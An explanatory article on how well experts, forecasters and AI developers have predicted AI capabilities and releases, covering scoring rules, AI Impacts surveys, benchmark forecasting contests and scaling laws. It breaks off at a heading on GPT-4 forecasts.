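# How well researchers and developers anticipate AI releases and their effects

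## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

AI forecasting means predicting when artificial intelligence systems will reach a given ability, when people will be able to use them, and what will change as a result. Forecasts come from academic researchers, the companies that build the systems, practised forecasters and bettors. Their surveys, tournaments, market prices and public statements since 2016 now form a written record long enough to compare with events. Most of the recent record concerns large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can answer questions, write software and do other tasks. Judging the record requires knowing which event a forecaster had in mind and how much a single correct or incorrect forecast can show about the forecaster's skill.

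### Four targets

The question "when will AI be able to do this?" can refer to the date of a capability, a release, adoption or effects. A capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not the public can use it. A release makes the system available to people outside the developer, either openly or to selected users. Adoption is how many people or organisations use it, how often and for what. Effects are the changes that follow, for instance in output, employment or security.

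For GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI, the first two were about seven months apart. Training ended in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, and the model was released in March 2023, together with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Someone who predicted in the summer of 2022 that no model this capable would exist before 2023 was therefore wrong, though almost nobody could have known it at the time, while someone who predicted that the public would not be using one before 2023 was right. OpenAI also began recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50. Few people would call that a release, but a forecasting question that mentioned "selected access" would need to specify whether it counted.

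The gap was partly deliberate. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further adjustment before the launch, partly because it feared the model would set off a race among developers. It also recruited forecasters with good records in competitions and asked them how the timing and publicity of the launch might affect such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would slow it. OpenAI launched in March. Release dates thus depend on managers' decisions as well as technical progress, so a forecast that only extends a technical trend leaves out those decisions.

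The later steps can move at very different speeds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and its human authors checked, distinguishes between a capability existing, its deployment in widely used products, and the start of measurable social change. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but quick adoption does not determine how soon the effects come. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

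### Who makes the forecasts

Researchers who answer surveys know the technical work firsthand, and a large sample shows how much opinion in the field varies. But they usually have no forecasting record and lose nothing by being wrong. Their answers also change with the wording of the question, and people who are optimistic about a field may be more likely to work in it.

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. They are practiced at handling probabilities but often know less about AI than domain experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and domain experts, the two groups were almost equally accurate on the short-run questions that have since closed. Members of the educated public did far worse. Participants' accuracy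 on those questions did not correlate significantly with their beliefs about risks by 2100, so a good short-run record is weak support for a long-run view.

On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Platforms such as Metaculus instead combine the forecasts of many users. Both react to news faster than an annual survey can. Markets are weaker on distant questions because traders must tie up money for years, and few do. When there is so little trading, someone, perhaps with a stake in an AI company, could manipulate the price.

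Developers know which models have finished training, how they score, and when the company plans to release them, while outsiders can only infer this. Developers also have scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's training error from its size, the amount of data and the computing power used. Other forecasters see little of this information. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, how much computation it used for training, or how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

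The leaders of these companies share that knowledge, but they also have investors to persuade and staff to recruit. Some observers treat their spending as a forecast backed by money. Sarma and colleagues consider this circular, because the boldest claims often come from the companies that invest the most, and a company may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a rival. A leader's forecast may still be right, but the leader's confidence alone is poor evidence for it.

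Scenario writers instead set out a sequence of events, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. They have to state what leads to what, and readers can check the scenario step by step. But each added detail makes the whole sequence less likely to come true. The single path a writer finds most plausible may also reach its final event well before the date by which the same writer would give that event a 50% chance of having happened.

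### From a statement to a score

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to settle whether the event happened. Forecasters call this resolution, and a good question states the rule for it in advance. Many older forecasts had no such rule. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and asks how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. "Artificial general intelligence", a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work, is similarly vague, so forecasting platforms have to replace it with tests that a referee can check. These tests are usually easier to meet than the broad definition, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' predicted dates earlier than those from surveys.

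For questions about dates or quantities, forecasters usually report a median. A person's median date is the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A group's median is the middle answer when its members' answers are sorted. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of the participants' forecasts in the 2022 tournament was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation.

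A median doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, so careful forecasts add a range. If someone gives 80% intervals for the scores of AI systems on twenty tests, about sixteen of the results should fall inside them. The share that does is called interval coverage. Coverage well below 80% means the ranges were too narrow, while coverage near 100% means they were wider than they needed to be, given what the forecaster knew.

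Calibration applies the same check to probabilities. About one in ten of the events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about one million resolved prediction-market contracts on four platforms, found that prices closely matched how often the events happened. When the study appeared in a journal in October 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low. Good calibration across all the contracts therefore does not show that prices in any one field are well calibrated.

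Calibration is also easy to achieve without knowing much. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Statisticians therefore look for sharpness too, which for a yes-or-no event means probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and they use scoring rules that reward both.

The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

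Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and lower is again better. Suppose one person gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 20%.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
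|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |

If the event happens, both people score badly, but the one who said 20% scores less badly. That one result doesn't settle who is the better forecaster. Suppose the first person gives a 5% chance to each of twenty separate events, the second gives 20% to each, and one of the twenty happens. The first person then scores better, with an average Brier score of 0.048 against the second's 0.07. The second person would score better only if more than one in eight such events happened.

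The Brier and log scores differ most when an event happens that the forecaster had nearly ruled out. A forecast of 1% then gets a Brier score of 0.98, and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998, which is almost the same. The log scores for those forecasts are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty. The choice of rule can therefore change how bad a missed forecast looks for sudden advances in AI, which many people have thought nearly impossible.

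Both rules are what statisticians call proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest belief. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the term before it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the score on average.

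### Two baselines

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Two simple baselines are usual. One assumes no change, so next year's figure will equal this year's and events that have not happened yet still won't happen. The other is trend extrapolation, which continues a measured trend at its past rate. A forecaster who cannot beat these baselines has added nothing to what a simple calculation would predict. Forecasters often express the comparison as a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's average Brier score to the baseline's. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 against a baseline of 0.20 has a skill score of 25%.

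By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, covering AI, climate technology and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or extrapolating the trend. The median of their forecasts did not beat trend extrapolation either, and there is only weak evidence that it did slightly better than assuming no change. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which simple rules predict well.

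In AI the two baselines can give very different forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite measurements in which the length of task that AI agents could complete half the time, counted in the hours a human professional would need, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If agents start at one hour, the forecast for fourteen months later is one hour under no change and four hours under the trend. Even a simple extrapolation requires the forecaster to choose a curve and a starting year, and different choices give different forecasts. For example, a straight line drawn through rising scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems, will eventually pass the maximum score, which is usually 100%.

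### Why a few AI questions prove little

The answers to different forecasting questions about AI tend to be correlated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of that correlation reflects the span of years involved, since a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores. This could come from a single general ability or from developers working on every skill at once. Either way, a forecaster who underestimates the overall pace of progress will be too low on mathematics, coding and general knowledge together.

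Ten missed forecasts may reflect a single error if the events are related. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten events and all ten happen. If the events were independent, the chance of that was one in ten billion, and the forecaster was clearly wrong. If all ten depended on a single cause, the chance was one in ten, which is ordinary bad luck. Real cases fall between the two. Statisticians estimate that *n* correlated questions are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between the errors. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.7 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation well for AI forecasts, and the figure for benchmark rankings is only a rough guide to it, but an effect of this size could make rankings of forecasters based on a dozen AI questions unreliable.

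Under the same arithmetic, a forecaster can also do well by gambling on one outcome that affects many questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in 2023 who is asked about American politics in 2025 and considers the presidential election a coin toss. If the forecaster picks a winner and answers every question as though that candidate had won, they have an even chance of an excellent total, and a better chance of coming first than a rival who honestly hedges. Someone who decided in 2022 that AI would move fast, and answered every question accordingly, made a bet of this kind. The 2022 tournament offers a partial check because it also included climate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024,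 for example, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. General optimism about technology would therefore have helped on the AI questions and hurt on the climate questions.

Hindsight also distorts the record, because people mainly revisit old forecasts after something striking has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the effect with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew everything about each outcome that could be known in advance, and an "extremist" added a large constant to each of that forecaster's predictions. Across all outcomes, the informed forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error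 of 1.16 against the informed forecaster's 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect attention only after a catastrophe or an upset benefit from exaggerating its probability. Similarly, a list of AI's most surprising advances favors people who always predict a leap, while a list of its broken promises favors people who always doubt. Fixing the set of questions before the answers are known guards against this bias.

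A subtler selection bias arises when closed questions are counted before all the deadlines have passed. If a question asks whether something will happen before 2030 and has already closed in 2026, the answer is normally yes. A count of closed questions therefore overrepresents events that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset for testing AI forecasters had closed early in this way, so a system with access to the test date could work out the answers to those questions without forecasting.

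It is also a mistake to judge a forecast by its median date alone. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2045. If it arrives in 2026, it falls within her 80% interval. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, her Brier score for that date is 0.25, the same as if it had, because she gave it even odds. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2045, that counts against her much more heavily. So does a run of medians that all miss on the same side. For ten unrelated events, such a run would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. For ten events in AI it could happen far more easily, because a single misjudgement of the pace of progress could skew every median.

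## Expert surveys and forecasting contests before ChatGPT, 2016 to 2022

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many researchers had thought this was about a decade away. Later that year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind most modern AI, made the opposite mistake and expected change too soon. He told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Software has matched specialists on some narrow image-reading tests, but Hinton's forecast left out the trials, purchases and changes in working practice that must happen before a new capability affects employment.

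Surveys and contests fix their questions in advance, so they leave less room for picking striking cases like these.

### How three answers become one date

The best-known series of surveys began in the spring of 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 responses. AI Impacts, a research group that took part in that survey, repeated it in 2022 and 2023. The survey's central question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which would exist once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the later surveys, AI Impacts told respondents to judge whether this is feasible, even if no one adopts it.

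AI Impacts asks half the respondents in these surveys in how many years they would expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that such machines exist. It asks the other half how likely such machines are to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions give AI Impacts three pairs of a year and a probability for each person.

It then fits a curve to each person's three points. The curve is a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times, which starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers control it, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. If *F*(*t*) is the curve's probability that the machines arrive within *t* years, a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

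(*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃))²

In 2023, for example, the median answers among respondents given fixed probabilities were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. For someone who gave exactly those answers, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years fits well, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

Finally, AI Impacts averages the probabilities from everyone's curves for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which is not the same as the median respondent's date. Suppose three people's curves stand at 95%, 55% and 0% thirty years from now. The average is 50%, so the headline date is thirty years away, even though two of the three people think the machines will more likely than not have arrived by then.

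Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers to test how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always match all three of a respondent's points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski then replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched all three points, and the combined result hardly changed.

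The method of combining the curves mattered more. Taking their median height at each year, instead of the average, gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Averaging the years themselves works badly because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, and the median was 20. Some people wrote "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years.

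### What the wording does

The two versions of the question produce very different answers, although a person who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should say so under either. In the 2023 survey, respondents who saw fixed probabilities gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. Those who saw fixed periods gave a median probability of only 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After curve-fitting, the two groups' dates were 17 and 34 years away. AI Impacts weights the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

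Asking about jobs instead of tasks produces an even larger gap. The surveys asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the forecast dates should be close. In 2023 they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

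Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, do not know why respondents gave later dates for the automation of occupations than for tasks. Respondents who received the occupations question first considered four particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, despite the instruction not to. The choice of question affects which date the public hears. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of these dates. Six of the seven gave only the earlier date, for tasks.

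### A thirteen-year shift in one year

The surveys can still show how opinion moved, since AI Impacts kept the method and most of the questions the same. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received 738 responses between June and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The October 2023 survey received 2,778 responses from researchers who had published at six venues, instead of the two used in 2022.

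| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance, all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks moved by only one year, even though AlphaGo's later successors, the first large language models and the first widely used image generators appeared in that period. The date then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. Surveying researchers from more venues does not seem to explain this shift, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar views to the rest.

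Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2025, while those surveyed in 2023 gave the same chance by 2027. The 2016 group was therefore at least as open to a very early arrival, although by 2023 the bulk of opinion had moved from the second half of the century to the first.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed researchers in late 2019 and analysed 296 responses. They combined the forecasts by taking the median shape and the median scale across all respondents and drawing one curve from them. This gave 2060 as the date when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The same method gave 2058 when they reanalysed the 2016 answers, which were about a harder target. The dates are similar, which is odd because the easier target should have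 an earlier one.

Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered in 2016 the original question again. For the 49 whose answers could be matched, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that researchers foresaw the advances of the next few years. For some narrower tasks, the expected dates had already become much earlier. The 2019 respondents expected an AI system to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the reanalysed 2016 answers. Grace and colleagues had originally reported 2049 from the 2016 survey, so part of the apparent change may come from the method.

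### Milestones that arrived early

It is too early to score the forecasts for 2047 and 2060, but the surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and some of the dates forecast for those have passed. The 2016 aggregate forecast was that AI systems would translate languages about as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024 and write good high-school essays by 2026. The translation date looks about right, but ChatGPT could write such essays at the end of 2022, some three years earlier than forecast.

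The errors in the 2022 survey are harder to explain, because its respondents had seen much more AI progress. In aggregate, they predicted that AI would be able to write short, readable Python code for a simple algorithm, such as sorting a list, from a specification and some examples by around 2027. ChatGPT did this routinely within months of the survey, and Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, could arguably do it in 2021. Respondents also expected that good history essays and sensible answers to open-ended factual questions were still in the future, but people were getting both from ChatGPT by the following winter.

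The forecasts may have been less wrong than they appear, for two reasons. First, the surveys had no one to judge whether a task had been achieved. The essay task required high grades and a clean result from plagiarism detectors, and the factual questions required answers better than those of an expert with internet access. On a strict reading, ChatGPT arguably fell short. Second, AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on its list, including any that a system might already have done, and a gamma curve starts at zero probability on the day of the survey. The aggregate date therefore always falls after the survey, even if the task is already feasible.

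Neither point explains a five-year gap on simple programming. Some respondents probably had not tried the latest systems. Machine learning is a broad field, so an expert on robotics or image recognition may know little about what a language model can do.

Between 2022 and 2023, even with the release of ChatGPT, researchers' expected dates became earlier for only 21 of the 32 tasks and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year. The expected date for all tasks moved by 13 years, which is strange given how little the dates for particular tasks moved. Perhaps researchers changed their minds more about the general direction of the field than about any single problem, or perhaps the distant date was only ever a rough impression. When AI Impacts asked which occupations machines would automate last, the largest group of answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical", the category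 that includes the respondents' own work.

### The 2021 contest on MATH

Survey respondents earn nothing for being accurate. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his group instead offered prizes for forecasts through the platform Hypermind. Forecasters had to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition problems that require a worked-out answer, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two tested whether systems could recognise actions in short videos and classify images altered to fool them.

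The first results came in 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to almost double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress was slower than forecast on the altered images, the only test of robustness.

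Google published the 50.3% score on MATH, from a language model called Minerva, on the last day that counted. If it had appeared a day later, the best score at the deadline would have been close to 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so they would still have underestimated how soon it would come.

The contest entrants had little reason to work hard, since each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over four years and 60 to 70 entrants, or about $20 per person for each question. The website also limited how wide a range some entrants could give. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, which could enter any range. Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's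 forecast for 2026, so the result was surprising even to people who had tried hard.

The original forecasts had also surprised Steinhardt, but by how bold they seemed. He had not expected a machine to get half the MATH problems right by 2025, and he thought most of his colleagues expected even less. None of those colleagues had registered a prediction, so the comparison rests on his impression of their views.

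In July 2022 Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for June 2023, and this time he did well. The best MATH score that June was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Metaculus users did slightly better. The MATH result fell within the range that Hypermind's entrants forecast, but their median forecast for MMLU, about 72.5%, was again far too low. Steinhardt had pointed out beforehand that combining two existing techniques should already give about 74%.

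He listed the ways someone might raise the MATH score and estimated how much each would add, rather than extending a trend. Further training on mathematical text (fine-tuning) might add about 5 percentage points, getting the model to write out its reasoning more effectively 3 to 5, and choosing better among many attempted answers 8. He did not expect all of these gains to happen, so he forecast a total rise of about 14 points. The actual rise was about 19. Most of his list held up, though he had left out that developers usually train larger models on more data as well. Still, being right on two questions in one year is not much of a record.

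Forecasts made in 2021 were less accurate for later years. The Hypermind entrants expected 31% on MATH by mid-2024 and 52% by mid-2025. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which had a deadline of 1 January 2025, resolved at 94.8%. In under four years, MATH went from a test that at least one critic called pointless, because it was so far beyond any machine, to one that was close to saturation.

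In the second round, at least one entrant skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. The other entrants were forecasting a score that GPT-4 had already reached before its release.

### Too low on benchmarks, too high elsewhere

Forecasters underestimated AI progress on MATH and MMLU, but Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias in either direction across a larger set of questions from the same period. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the tournament, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023.

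The forecasts were balanced overall, but they erred in opposite directions on different subjects. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. When they overestimated, they were often far off, and the true figure was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th.

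Prieto doubts that the questions support the conclusion that AI systems improved faster than expected while their effects on the world lagged. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions had closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or very soon after.

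The forecasts were also not very informative. Metaculus uses a version of the log score in which zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the possible range, and higher is better. Forecasts in this tournament averaged 0.70, against 2.17 for comparable questions across the site. About 30% did no better than the even spread, despite the prize money. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual or attracted less effort.

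### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest contest of the period was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, ending just before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants forecast the long-term dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, along with many nearer-term events, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The organisers hoped to learn whether people who disagreed about these dangers could change each other's minds, and whether more accurate forecasters held different views of the dangers.

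Four outcomes among the 38 resolved questions concerned AI systems' scores on tests. Besides MATH and MMLU there was QuALITY, which checks whether a system understands long passages of text, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard there in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

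| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and superforecasters both gave all four outcomes probabilities that were too low, and the superforecasters' were much lower. If each outcome is treated as a yes-or-no event, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Because the four outcomes are closely related, the results in the table are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

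The AI gold medal at the Olympiad was the biggest surprise, and forecasters outside the tournament also expected it too late. After Minerva's result in the summer of 2022, the Metaculus forecast for the medal moved from about ten years away to about seven, but it took only three.

Part of the experts' advantage on MATH may simply have come from keeping up with the news. The tournament had an early and a late round of forecasts, and many of the early ones date from about the time Minerva was released and scored 50.3%. In the early round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. The AI experts' forecasts were much higher from the start, quite possibly because more of them had heard about Minerva. By the end, the experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%. The superforecasters had also raised their forecast, but it was still too low.

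Over all 38 questions, however, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI but no better overall. The simplest explanation is that the "experts" were different groups of people, because the organisers judged specialists on questions in their own fields. The overall result therefore combined good forecasts from AI researchers with forecasts from specialists in climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The climate specialists did not repeat the AI researchers' success. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts'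 was $3.50. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected more change than superforecasters did, and that change happened in AI but mostly not in green technology.

The mix of questions also affected the scores. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and on these the lower probability always scores better. Using the Brier scores above, the experts' lead on the four AI outcomes adds up to about 0.94. Superforecasters could make that up by gaining about 0.028 on each of the other 34 questions, which is almost exactly the gain from saying 4% when an expert says 17% about something that does not happen. This is only an illustration, since many of the real questions asked for quantities, but it shows how forecasters who habitually give low probabilities can lose heavily on a few surprises and make up the loss through small gains on other questions.

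That kind of caution takes no special knowledge, which is probably why individual participants, expert or not, failed to beat the two simple baselines. But simple rules were unreliable on the AI questions. Anyone who assumed in 2022 that nothing would change would have ruled out the Olympiad medal.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, a disagreement similar to the one over the Olympiad.

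### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Forecasters often use specialists' opinions as evidence, and specialists rely on one another's opinions in the same way, which only works if they know what their colleagues think. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues tested whether researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, knew this about their own field. Their NLP Community Metasurvey collected 480 responses. Respondents gave their opinions on disputed questions, then guessed how many other respondents would agree.

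One statement held that, with the computing power and data that might exist this century, scaling up existing techniques (making models larger and training them on more data) would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed, while the average guess was that 47% would.

Researchers thought belief in scaling was almost three times as common as it was. They underestimated support for older ideas in the field, such as the need to build linguistic structure into language systems, which about half the respondents believed in. This may be because people who believed in scaling worked at prominent companies and announced striking results, while those who doubted it had less occasion to speak up, but the survey doesn't show whether this was the reason.

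The survey also cannot show who was right about scaling, because the statement covers the whole century and sets a very high bar. A researcher could reject it and still expect larger models to improve quickly. But the mismatch matters, because anyone who judged expert opinion by the field's conversation in the summer before ChatGPT would have thought that language researchers expected far more from scaling than they did.

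AI Impacts found a similar blind spot in 2023, when it asked AI researchers how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot". Yet when respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of its arrival to reach 50%, about a seventh said 7 years or less, and another seventh said 50 or more.

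## What developers could predict from scaling laws, 2020 to 2023

Unlike most forecasters in those surveys and contests, developers had measurements from their own training runs. From 2020, they could use these measurements to forecast how well a much larger language model would predict text, before paying to train it. They could predict much less about what the model would be able to do.

### How a scaling law works

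A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers call the model's error the loss. It is the log score described earlier, calculated for each token that actually came next and averaged over a large sample of text. A loss of 2.30 means the model typically gave the right token a 10% chance.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Ten times more computing power, or compute, cut the loss by about 11%, and this held across many orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of the trend weakening but expected it to flatten eventually, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Later versions of the formula therefore include a floor:

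loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *C* is the compute used in training, *a* and *b* set the height and steepness of the curve, and *c* is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used.

Suppose a laboratory trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and their losses are 3.00, 2.60 and 2.30. The loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.30, so the second drop was three quarters of the first. If each further tenfold increase shrinks the drop by the same ratio, the loss will approach 1.40 but never go below it, and a model with 10,000 times the compute of the third will have a loss of 1.68. If the third loss had been 2.32, the same calculation would give 1.82. Because small errors can change the prediction this much, laboratories fit the curve to many runs and keep the training method as constant as they can.

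The early laws were less reliable for deciding how to allocate compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with similar compute to its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and much more text, and Chinchilla performed better. Developers who had followed the 2020 advice could have trained better models for the same money.

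Scaling laws let a laboratory tell its managers or investors roughly what loss to expect from a given budget. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, said that this "de-risks" the investment. Engineers could also test a new idea on small models to see whether it improved the scaling curve, and look for a bug when a large run had a higher loss than the curve predicted.

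Scaling laws could also give developers a reason not to invest in an application. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict how people would rate films, and the predictions improved steadily with model size. Extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised software. They concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models for this purpose for several years.

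### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

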